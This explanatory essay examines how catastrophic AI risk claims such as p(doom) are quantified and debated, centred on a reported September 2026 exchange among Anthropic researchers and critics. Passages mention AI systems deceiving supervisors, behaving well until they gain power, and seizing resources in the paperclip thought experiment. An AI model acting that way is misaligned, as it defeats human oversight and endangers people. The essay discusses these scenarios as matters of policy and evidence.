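# Putting numbers on catastrophic risk claims, and when extreme scenarios should count in technology policy

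## The dispute and the concepts it rests on

A catastrophic risk claim is a statement that some event or technology could do harm on the scale of a continent or the whole human species. People have made such claims about asteroids, nuclear reactors, particle colliders, laboratory work on pathogens, climate change and artificial intelligence. Most describe an extreme scenario, meaning a course of events that ends in very large and often irreversible harm, such as the death of a tenth of humanity. Such events are rare or have never happened, so nobody can check the claims against a long record. Without such a record, people have long disagreed about whether someone who gives a warning should also give the public a probability, and about what to do when no good estimate exists.

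### The exchange of September 2026

The argument reached a mass audience in the second week of September 2026 through a handful of posts on the social network X. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On the night of September 8, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), backed Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger wrote, and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quoted a colleague, Samuel Marks, who wrote that AI developers believe their technology could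 cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and that senior employees worry most. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Marks was posting in a personal capacity.

Hubinger's claim was narrower than many headlines suggested. According to Sky News, he called the risk from present models low and said he feared a superintelligence that would arise when AI builds smarter versions of itself. A BBC report reprinted by Nairobi Law Monthly pointed out that he did not explain how such a system would attack humanity. The next day, the British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger's estimate in a letter asking the prime minister to seek a multinational treaty on AI.

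AI researchers have exchanged such figures for years under the name p(doom), an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists estimates of 99.99% from the safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these people mean literal extinction, Scribner notes, and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society, so they are not all estimating the same thing.

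Surveys have the same problem. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The typical answer, which Nolan recalls, was 5% when the question covered AI advances in general and 10% when it specified that humans lose control of advanced AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so the second figure should not exceed the first. The question's wording evidently affected the answers as much as the respondents' knowledge did.

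### What the critics objected to

The most common complaint was that the 10% was not based on data. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called it "a hunch with a percent sign" and contrasted it with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which are based on more than a century of aviation records. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that the public takes a percentage from an alignment lead as an expert estimate, though no field has a record of predicting AI extinction. During the Covid pandemic, by contrast, epidemiologists could study populations and compare earlier outbreaks. Gold also remarked that Hubinger left college only in 2019. That point is weaker, because thirty more years of experience would not have supplied a record that no field has.

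Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, made a similar case and cited an earlier estimate from Hubinger of about 80%. The two figures are less inconsistent than they look, because the 80% referred to existential risk from AI with no ten-year limit, and "more than 10%" is a minimum. But few readers could have known that, and reports of the newer figure began omitting details almost immediately. Shendruk's own article moved Hubinger's deadline up to 2030, apparently confusing it with Coxon's.

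Others asked what the number was a probability of. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, argued that "AI" is far too broad a word for the danger. He took Hubinger to mean one narrow type of program, an agent with hacking tools and few restrictions that runs for days without supervision. Hubinger's stated worry about self-improving systems suggests he meant something else, which lends some support to Newport's complaint about vagueness. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, was more troubled by the lack of a causal explanation. In Marcus (2026), *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, he wrote that he had never seen anyone explain with sophistication how a superintelligent machine with a motive would go on to kill everyone.

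Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and some sceptics also thought the warnings were advertising. Drake Thomas, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied on X that he and his colleagues were simply scared. The companies' motives are weak evidence about the number, since a company could profit from a true warning.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) asked what a sensible estimate would look like. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who had called 10% "not unreasonable" and said in the same interview that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford then turned to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades studying how well experts predict. Tetlock found that many experts speak too vaguely to be held to account. His remedy was to tie each forecast to an objective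 measure, set a deadline and wait, but waiting does not work when the forecast is human extinction.

Harford also asked what the numbers are for. People make predictions as small talk, to attract attention or to build a reputation, and he suspected that p(doom) is more useful for these purposes than for making decisions. Focusing on AI extinction also draws attention away from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. He told a story about a mainframe computer maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked what kind of machine would supply it. Their forecast might have been perfectly accurate without helping them anticipate laptops. Harford thinks preventing AI from killing everyone deserves a serious conversation, but doubts that swapping percentages is a good way to begin it.

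Some of the most alarmed people also dislike putting a number on the probability of doom. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that a useful probability would depend on what people do about the risk, and that two people with the same number may expect events to go very differently. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* records his further complaint that most people asked for the figure were never trained to express it meaningfully.

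Part of the dispute arises because people inside and outside AI laboratories understand the same number differently. Inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put it. Outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety give one-in-ten odds that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The argument was still going in late November, when Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, challenged the blogger Scott Alexander, whose estimates of AI extinction run from one in five to one in three. Pinker observed that this made extinction likelier than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. He took the Rubio odds from a betting market, where traders lose money when they are wrong, whereas Alexander's figure is a personal judgement.

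### Where a probability comes from

Pinker's comparison works as a jab because percentages can mean very different things. A probability may rest on an observed frequency. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt found from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that anyone with the same records could check his calculation. A probability may also rest on a trusted model. Astronomers use the law of gravity and measurements of a newly found asteroid's path to calculate its chance of hitting the Earth, even though that asteroid has never hit the Earth before. Or a probability may rest on personal judgement, as Hubinger's 10% does.

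This last sort of number is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes something will happen, whether or not a record or model supports that belief. One standard way to define it exactly is with a bet. Someone whose probability of rain tomorrow is 10% should regard ten cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Gold grants that such numbers help people compare beliefs and revise them when news arrives. But one person's willingness to pay a price gives nobody else a reason to pay it, and no one could collect on a ticket for human extinction.

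Frequencies also require judgement, because someone has to decide what to count. A reference class is the set of past events that an analyst treats as similar enough to a new event to estimate how often it happens. To estimate a driver's chance of a crash, an insurer could look at all drivers, those of the same age, or those of the same age who commute at night, and each class would give a different rate. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that for car accidents the choice might shift the answer by 20% or so, which insurers can tolerate. For AI it could shift the answer from almost nothing to almost certain, because an analyst who counts past inventions that frightened people finds no extinctions, while one who counts animal species that met a far more capable competitor finds many.

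The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between these situations in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. A champagne maker, in one of his examples, cannot tell which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and so can treat the breakage as an ordinary cost. A merchant selling a wholly new product has no such record to consult. Knight thought that business consisted largely of making estimates under uncertainty, and that these estimates differ in kind from the champagne maker's. Later writers speak of deep uncertainty when informed people cannot agree on a model or a probability for the outcomes that matter. The range of views from LeCun to Yampolskiy seems to qualify.

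A forecaster's record might persuade an outsider to trust a personal estimate. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events then happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about thirty of them. The result from a single day is almost no evidence of calibration, and the result of an extinction forecast is even less. Suppose one person puts the chance of AI extinction by 2036 at 10% and another at 0.01%. They therefore give survival probabilities of 90% and 99.99%. If humanity is still here in 2036, that result favours the second person by a factor of only about 1.1, although their estimates of extinction differ a thousandfold. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Forecasters can still build a record on other questions, and Tetlock now takes part in a project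 in which AI systems forecast smaller AI disasters, which people can observe.

### Expected loss and tail risk

Probabilities matter to policy mostly because people multiply them by something. Expected loss is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of its harm. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths has an expected loss of

1/1,000 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths.

The sum lets an official compare a rare disaster with an everyday hazard that reliably kills a thousand people. It also explains why small probabilities of extinction attract so much attention. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute without being sure how worried to be. He writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be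 over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population.

An expected loss is only as reliable as the estimates multiplied to get it. If the chance of the million deaths could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the expected loss could be anywhere from 10 to 10,000 deaths. Gowers's calculation likewise depends on the 0.1%, which he offers as a supposition.

Some analysts split the calculation further. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) answered the Anthropic posts with the formula R = H × E × V. The risk (R) is the probability of a hazard (H) times the value of what lies in its path (the exposure, E) times the share of that value the hazard would destroy (the vulnerability, V). If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flood, a million people live on the flood plain, and one in ten of them could not escape, the expected loss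 is 100 deaths. Benthall objected that the posts did not specify these terms: "AI" is too imprecise to serve as a hazard, and it is hard to say which outcomes are "similarly bad" to extinction.

An average can also hide where the harm comes from. Tail risk is the risk from outcomes that are improbable but far worse than the typical one. Suppose a hazard kills ten people in 999 years out of every thousand and a million people in the remaining year. It kills about 1,010 people a year on average, and 99% of those deaths fall in that one year. A record without such a year is weak evidence about the tail, because someone who studied a century of records would have about a 90% chance of seeing none and would then report that the hazard kills ten people a year.

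### Three positions

People who agree on all these definitions still part ways over what to do with a warning like Hubinger's.

One view is that a warning should influence policy only if its author can attach a probability and show the record or model that produced it. Supporters argue that anyone can imagine a disaster, and that a government that acted on every frightening story would have no way to rank them. They think unsupported figures don't help, even when many are pooled. Shendruk writes that combining the experts' baseless numbers yields "a single baseless number".

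**One position is that people should always give a number, however rough.** People who decline to estimate must still decide how much to worry, and a stated figure at least shows others where they disagree. *In partial defence of p(doom)* describes how a number can guide a conversation. If an AI company employee answers "less than 1%", the conversation should be about whether the danger is real. If the employee answers 80%, it can go straight to what they ought to do. Zucker, in *Against “Nothing Ever Happens”*, sees refusing to form a view as a way to avoid ever being wrong, and notes that nobody would tell the public to relax about an asteroid with a 10% chance of hitting the Earth.

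**Some scenarios must count without a number.** Gold wants researchers to keep warning people and explaining how things could go wrong, but without giving percentages. *Stop talking about p(doom)* notes that campaigners convinced the world of the dangers of climate change, nuclear war and asteroid impacts without leading with specific probabilities, though scientists did estimate them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used similar language when he backed the September warning. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI catastrophically and irreversibly. A stronger version of the position is that a plausible path to disaster is enough to justify precautions when the harm would be permanent and no estimate can be trusted.

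Anyone judging a catastrophe claim can start with this disagreement and decide whether the claim needs a number. If it does, the next step is to state the scenario precisely enough to assign it a probability. Past events, physics and accident models may then supply an estimate. If they can't, forecasters may, provided there is some reason to trust them. Any estimate must then be corrected for the chance that the calculation is wrong. It makes sense only after these steps to weigh a huge loss against a tiny or poorly known probability, to choose a policy when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and to decide which scenarios belong in official decisions.

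## Whether a catastrophe claim needs a number

People who ask for a probability usually have a use for it. An official wants to rank dangers, and a finance minister wants to know how much protection is worth buying. A critic may just want the person giving the warning to make a claim that could be proved wrong. A warning without a probability satisfies none of them, though some have stronger grounds for objecting than others.

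### What people use the number for

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, write that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about extinction by alien invasion. Nobody can rule out an invasion, and it might be as deadly as a nuclear war. If officials considered only whether a threat was possible and how deadly it might be, they would have no reason to put nuclear war above aliens, so the reason has to be that nuclear war is more likely.

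Ranking risks doesn't always require numbers, though. Most people would put nuclear war first without calculating anything, and a bad number can make a ranking worse. Suppose an official lists AI at 10% because one researcher said so, and a reactor accident at 1 in 10,000 because engineers traced every way the pumps could fail. AI would then rank higher partly because the researcher was willing to guess.

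It is harder to judge whether a restriction is justified without a number for the risk. The economist Tyler Cowen discussed AI risk on the podcast EconTalk in May 2023. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) posted the show's summary of his argument that people who fear extinction by AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is "far from certain". Whether they are too willing depends on how likely extinction is, and "far from certain" could describe a probability of 40% or one in a billion. A restriction that would be easily justified at 40% would be absurd at one in a billion.

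Individuals face the same calculation. Gowers wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. He would hardly have asked this if the chance were one in a million. He had no settled figure when he joined his advisory panel, but sitting on a panel takes little effort, and people can reasonably take small steps against a danger they cannot measure.

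In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, objected instead that the position of the campaigners he was answering was unscientific. He described their proposals as ranging from a ban on AI development to air strikes on data centres. He asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. The usual reply, he said, was that he couldn't prove a catastrophe wouldn't happen.

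A probability of extinction does little to satisfy him, because humanity's survival would be only weak evidence for a low forecast over a high one. His question about the danger zone is more useful. A theory of how AI becomes dangerous should imply smaller events that people could see before a catastrophe, and people can put numbers on those events.

Suppose an optimist puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, and the chance that AI agents black out a national power grid within five years at 1%. A pessimist gives 10% for the catastrophe and 80% for the blackout. If the blackout happens, it favours the pessimist by 80 to 1. Five years without one would favour the optimist by about 5 to 1, since the optimist gave that result a probability of 99% and the pessimist gave it 20%. The figures also limit how far each can move on the larger question, because

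P(catastrophe, given a blackout) ≤ P(catastrophe) / P(blackout).

After a blackout, the optimist's probability of catastrophe could rise a hundredfold, to 1%. The pessimist had mostly expected the blackout, so the pessimist's probability could rise to at most 12.5%. If they had only called AI "a remote risk" and "a serious risk", each could say afterwards that events supported their view.

Critics of AI safety researchers often complain about this kind of stretching. In one version of the complaint, quoted by a commenter on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the researchers worried about models trained with 10²³ arithmetical operations, which turned out to be safe, and then about models trained with 10²⁴, which were safe too. If researchers move the warning to the next model each time, no number of safe models can count as evidence against it.

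Probabilities would make such a run informative. Two people could both warn that each of four models "might be dangerous" when one means a 2% chance of disaster and the other means 50%. The first should expect all four to be safe, since 0.98⁴ is about 92%. The second would give that outcome only a 6% chance, so four safe models should make them doubt their estimate.

### Cowen's request for a model

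On the same podcast, Cowen asked for more than a probability. He said he had asked many well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model" of how AI would end the world, and that some twenty years of serious discussion had not produced one. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a 2023 forum post, records his comparison with Covid and climate change, where people who are worried can point to models. Anyone can examine those models' assumptions, decide whether to accept them, and test the models against data.

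Readers of the post disagreed about whether to try modelling the risk. One built a small model in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly less aligned once they are better at deceiving people than people are at supervising them. This reader sent it to Cowen and reported that Cowen agreed it was cool but not evidence. Another thought using mathematics would be a pretence of knowledge when people know so little about where the technology leads. A third said the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had already broken the path to disaster into steps that must all happen, and guessed that Cowen wouldn't like that either.

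Economists have since taken up the subject. The newsletter Faster, Please! discusses *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner's paper on extinction risk and economic growth. Formal economics still requires judgement, because an economist can work out how much growth people should give up to avoid a 1% or a 10% chance of extinction without knowing which figure is right.

Nobody writing about AI extinction can fully meet the standard Cowen's comparison sets, because there have been no AI takeovers to test a model against. He is right, though, that a model lets outsiders see which assumptions to dispute, which a bare estimate of 10% does not. For example, the reader's small model gives the wrong answer if supervision improves faster than deception, and people can argue about whether it will.

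### Probabilities for events that happen once

Alexander has spent years answering people who think that probability makes sense only for repeatable events, such as drawing balls from an urn. His *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) begins with the imprecision of ordinary speech. A team of experts might conclude that people are very unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. But "very unlikely" also describes reaching Pluto by then, which would take enormous luck, or the Andromeda galaxy, which would take new physics. Speakers soon run out of adverbs to distinguish such cases, and a figure like "about 5%" avoids follow-up questions about how unlikely they mean.

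Vague words also hide disagreement. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts that, days after Hubinger's post, Dario Amodei wrote that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. One reader may take "could" to mean one chance in a thousand and another an even chance. Both would agree with the sentence despite disagreeing about the danger. Intelligence agencies have known about this problem for decades. The CIA veteran Richards Heuer described an exercise in which 23 NATO officers assigned percentages to phrases such as "probably" and "highly unlikely", and their answers for the same phrase varied widely.

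People misread numbers too. Lina Khan, while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor report that this bewildered experts, and say they would keep the label for someone whose p(doom) was about a thousand times lower, or 0.015%. But because Khan gave a figure, people could see a disagreement that they would have missed if she had only said she was optimistic.

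Alexander also denies that a probability is a claim to expertise. He compares a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unfamiliar process whose two outcomes someone has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. The probability of heads is 50% in all three cases, though a person knows far more about the fair coin than about the unfamiliar process. He would likewise give 0.001% to both the idea that vaccines cause autism, which dozens of excellent studies contradict, and the idea that drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has ever proposed. Anyone who wants to know how much work went into an estimate can ask.

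This is a good answer to people who think every percentage is falsely precise, but it also supports a good deal of what Hubinger's critics say. If an estimate of 10% can come from either years of study or a moment's thought, the figure alone gives a policymaker little reason to act on it.

### What a state can justify

Narayanan and Kapoor are more careful than most of the September critics. They largely agree with Alexander that people can give probabilities to unique events, and they don't mind researchers or companies forecasting human extinction from AI, but they object to governments relying on these forecasts. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to justify them, because others can decline the bet, but citizens can't opt out of a law. A policymaker who restricts citizens because of a forecast has to explain the forecast to them, and can't do that unless the forecaster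 has explained it first.

They base this on a principle of legitimate power, that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Explanation matters most when a policy imposes large burdens that fall far more heavily on some people than on others. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The companies and users who benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a danger they may see no sign of.

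Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three known ways to convince a sceptic. One is induction, which means counting events in a reference class. Analysts of AI have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with what forecasters are most unsure about, whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it.

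The deductive way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a trusted theory. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with Sherlock Holmes, who announces before a stakeout that the chance of catching his suspect is exactly two-thirds. Holmes has worked out that the man is hunting for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon, so his only uncertainty is which bust holds it. Nobody understands AI development that well. Some researchers have tried to calculate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the brain. But they also have to guess the brain's computing power, and even a correct answer wouldn't establish whether people could control the AI.

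That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard as an independent method because the forecaster must still draw on past cases or a theory, but doesn't have to show them. A good record doesn't help much either. If a brilliant election forecaster predicted, without giving evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it. They also calculate that no feasible number of scored forecasts would reveal that someone habitually overstates the probability of very rare events.

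Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer that experts leave out percentages when they only want to signal that they think a risk is significant. They do not conclude that a warning without a number is worthless, and they call the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk "admirably blunt", though they strongly disagree with it.

Narayanan and Kapoor developed the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University. They call a risk speculative if its true size might be zero and further research could settle the question, and they put a catastrophe from misaligned AI in this class. The asteroid YR4 posed a risk of the same kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements resolved the matter. A 10% chance of nuclear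 war in the next decade would be different, because it would mostly reflect events that haven't happened yet, which no measurement could resolve.

The asteroid YR4 is an awkward comparison for AI risk. Astronomers had a well-founded probability that it would hit Earth in 2032, and they could find out years in advance whether it would. There is no guarantee that research on AI will finish before dangerous systems exist, if they ever do. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) objects to creating a category of speculative risk and then giving it low priority. The project's forecasters expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. On that timetable, waiting for the uncertainty to clear could mean waiting too long.

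Nuclear war also poses a problem for the argument from legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor offer their 10% only as an illustration, and there is no long record or reliable theory to support a precise figure. Governments still spend heavily on preventing nuclear war, and few citizens dispute their right to do so. The weapons exist, they have been used on two cities, and anyone can understand how a crisis might escalate. Evidence and a clear mechanism can evidently justify costly government action even without a reliable probability.

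### When "unknown" turns into "safe"

A risk may be large even if nobody can estimate it. Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine (*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

He was answering an essay by Cowen that The Free Press also published as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. Cowen had written that when the printing press and fossil fuels were new, nobody had much idea what they would change, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. Cowen called extinction "a distant possibility, just like every other future" and argued that society should go ahead with AI.

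Alexander looked for a better version of this and tested each attempt on a hypothetical case in which astronomers have just seen a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. People have no record of starships to consult, so the answer depends on what they compare the starship to. New things in general have almost never killed everyone, which suggests the starship probably won't, but a different comparison would give a different answer. If they instead count possible outcomes, the estimate depends on how many they list. Death has a 1% chance if it is one of a hundred outcomes, which might include the aliens being missionaries or wanting to buy uranium for their reactor, and a lower chance if someone thinks of more.

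Treating a danger as zero until someone proves it mistakes a lack of evidence for evidence of safety. According to Alexander, doctors early in the Covid pandemic found no study of whether the virus spread between people. They reassured the public that there was no evidence it did, though they also had no evidence that it didn't.

Alexander's own rule for ignorance is less convincing. He says someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Suppose that person considers three statements: AI will kill everyone, AI will cause some lesser catastrophe, and AI will do neither. Only one can be true, so they can't all get 50%. The probability each one gets depends on how the person divides up the possibilities, which is what Alexander objected to when the starship had a hundred possible missions. The rule may not matter much for AI because, as Alexander points out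 in his 2024 post, people know quite a lot, including that most technologies don't destroy the world.

Cowen also argued that it is easier to describe a collapse than to explain how things would keep working, so people who argue about the future for long enough tend to talk themselves into pessimism. Alexander did not respond to this point. If Cowen is right, readers should discount a fluent disaster story, but they would need some idea of how much, and Cowen doesn't give one.

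Confident reassurance should meet the same standard as confident alarm. Andreessen asked what would falsify the warnings, but he also wrote that "AI will not destroy the world" and that a machine will no more come alive than a toaster will, without naming any observation that would change his mind. In September 2026 Marcus told readers they needn't worry about extinction within five years, and Franzen wrote in his headline that he wasn't worried and they shouldn't be either. Neither gave a probability, so readers can't tell whether they put the risk at one in a hundred or one in a million.

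Narayanan and Kapoor are open to the same objection. After arguing that nobody can estimate the risk, they wrote in 2024 that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader replied beneath the essay that if governments should choose policies that help even when the risk is negligible, they should also make sure the policies help when the risk is high. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this argument. They admit that the effects of restrictions are also uncertain, including whether they would help or harm, and ask for policies that do no harm if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

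### Who has to make the case

Once both sides admit uncertainty, they usually argue about who has the burden of proof. Cowen thinks that people who fear extinction need a more convincing case before anyone gives up freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and apply the rule strictly. They list reasons why forecasters might overestimate the danger. For example, people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and a high p(doom) can signal membership among safety researchers. They say in a footnote that there are also reasons for underestimating it, but they leave those aside because the estimates campaigners use to justify restrictions are the high ones.

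This is a fair way to cross-examine a campaigner, but anyone who corrects only the upward errors will end up with an estimate of the risk that is too low.

The opposite rule puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the danger. A drug company, for example, has to show that a pill is safe before selling it. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten called the quarrel over which rule applies "null hypothesis football", in which each side tries to pass the burden of proof to the other. One side assumes there is no risk until someone demonstrates it, and the other assumes there is a risk until someone demonstrates safety.

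The democratic principle doesn't settle the dispute. People who think AI may kill them are also living with a policy based on a belief they reject, that the technology is safe enough to build. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a state coerces people when it forbids something but not when it allows it. That answer is plausible for small harms but becomes less so as the possible harm grows and falls on people who had no say.

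In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the more extraordinary a measure is, the stronger its justification has to be. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, if it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and if it bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders. They don't rule out precaution, and they regard American limits on chip exports as modest. Licences that gave a government continuing authority over which models companies may release would need a much stronger justification.

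Encryption is one of their historical examples of mistaken precaution. American officials feared that criminals would use it to hide from the police. The government imposed export controls, proposed that every system include a back door for its own use, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and the executive eventually rolled back the restrictions, and online banking now depends on the technology. The episode is good evidence that precaution can be harmful and mistaken, but the government was able to reverse this mistake, which would be impossible after an extinction.

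Waiting also carries risk if preparation is slow. *Radical Optionality* (2026) assumes that AI may change the world within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did, and that governments will need years to build institutions that can oversee it. If both are true, a government that waits for proof before it starts preparing could be unable to act when the proof arrives.

### Number, evidence and mechanism

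Much of this argument repeats itself because people ask for a number, for evidence or for a mechanism as though these were the same thing. Suppose an inspector says a dam above a town has a 3% chance of failing this winter but won't explain why. The town council has a number, but no evidence or mechanism. Suppose instead that a farmer reports muddy water seeping from the foot of the dam, a little more each week. The farmer has evidence, but doesn't know how likely a collapse is or how seepage would lead to one. Or suppose an engineer explains that if the floodgates jammed in a storm, water would pour over the top and wash the earth wall away. The engineer has a mechanism, but has never seen the gates jam and can't say how often they might.

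The council would respond differently to each warning. If it trusted the inspector, it could use the 3% figure to decide whether to pay for an evacuation plan. It would send someone to look at the seepage the farmer described, and it would have someone grease the gates the engineer described.

Claims about AI also don't always combine a number, data and a mechanism. Hubinger's post gave a number but no data or mechanism. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *AI as Normal Technology* that researchers have evidence of deceptive behaviour in leading AI models. That evidence doesn't establish a probability of extinction, and somebody would still have to explain how such behaviour leads to extinction.

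The best-known mechanism for an AI catastrophe comes from a thought experiment about an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It realises that power would help, takes control of the world's resources and uses up what people need to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this story without mentioning a probability. They say that a robot that took orders so literally might steal the first time someone sent it to fetch paperclips from a shop, and that its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it power over anything important. People who believe in the danger reply that a cleverer system would behave well until it had enough power. Both sides can then look for signs of this behaviour in real models.

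Critics of catastrophe claims want different kinds of support. Marcus and Benthall wanted the danger explained, so a better-researched percentage would not have satisfied them. Shendruk wanted data, and a vivid story would not have been enough. Cowen wants the mechanism written as equations and then tested.

The support a catastrophe claim needs depends on the action it is meant to justify. A plausible mechanism or an unexplained observation is enough to justify research and closer monitoring. Giving a danger priority over others requires at least a rough range for its probability. Banning a product requires evidence that its makers and users can examine, and one person's probability estimate doesn't become such evidence when newspapers repeat it. A mechanism is the most reasonable of these to ask for, because someone can describe one without a record of past disasters or skill at forecasting.

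## Stating a scenario so that its probability can be estimated

Hubinger's September post gave an outcome, the death of all humans, and a deadline of ten years. Many warnings have neither. But he left open whether a plague that a terrorist designed with AI would count, and whether governments would respond to the danger or carry on as they are. Two people could expect the same future and still give different probabilities because they answered these questions differently.

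A scenario is precise enough to estimate when any two people with a full record of later events would agree on whether it happened. Whoever states it has to specify the outcome, how severe it must be to count, the deadline, what counts as the cause, and which policies are in force in the meantime.

### Outcome, deadline and cause

Marks's phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" has no threshold, so one reader may include a permanent dictatorship and another may not. The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used a stricter test, which required that more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period be dead by its end. Anyone with population figures could check whether that had happened, and the five-year window excludes harm that builds up over generations.

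A longer deadline can only raise the probability. In the same survey, the median expert, asked to assume rapid AI progress, put the probability of an AI catastrophe of this size at 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100. Carlsmith (2021) chose 2070 as the deadline in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see his claims confirmed or refuted.

The cause is harder to specify. Suppose a military AI system mistakes a flock of birds for missiles and a general launches a nuclear strike. Some people would call the result an AI catastrophe and others a nuclear war. The institute's forecasters disagreed in a similar way when they compared the risk from AI with the risk from all causes. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every path to disaster that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as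 substantial risks even without AI. A workable rule for someone deciding on AI policy is to count any disaster that would not have happened without AI, and to state that rule alongside the estimate.

### The policies a forecast takes for granted

Forecasters often leave their policy assumptions unstated, which can make a number useless for the decision it is meant to inform. Suppose an engineer gives a town a 1% chance of flooding this decade. If she assumed that the council would keep repairing the levee, the council can't conclude from her estimate that the repairs are a waste of money, because the chance might be 30% without them.

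The mistake is harder to spot when a forecaster merely thinks protection is likely. Suppose someone is 90% sure that governments will impose strong safeguards on AI, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% with the safeguards and 20% without them. The overall forecast is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

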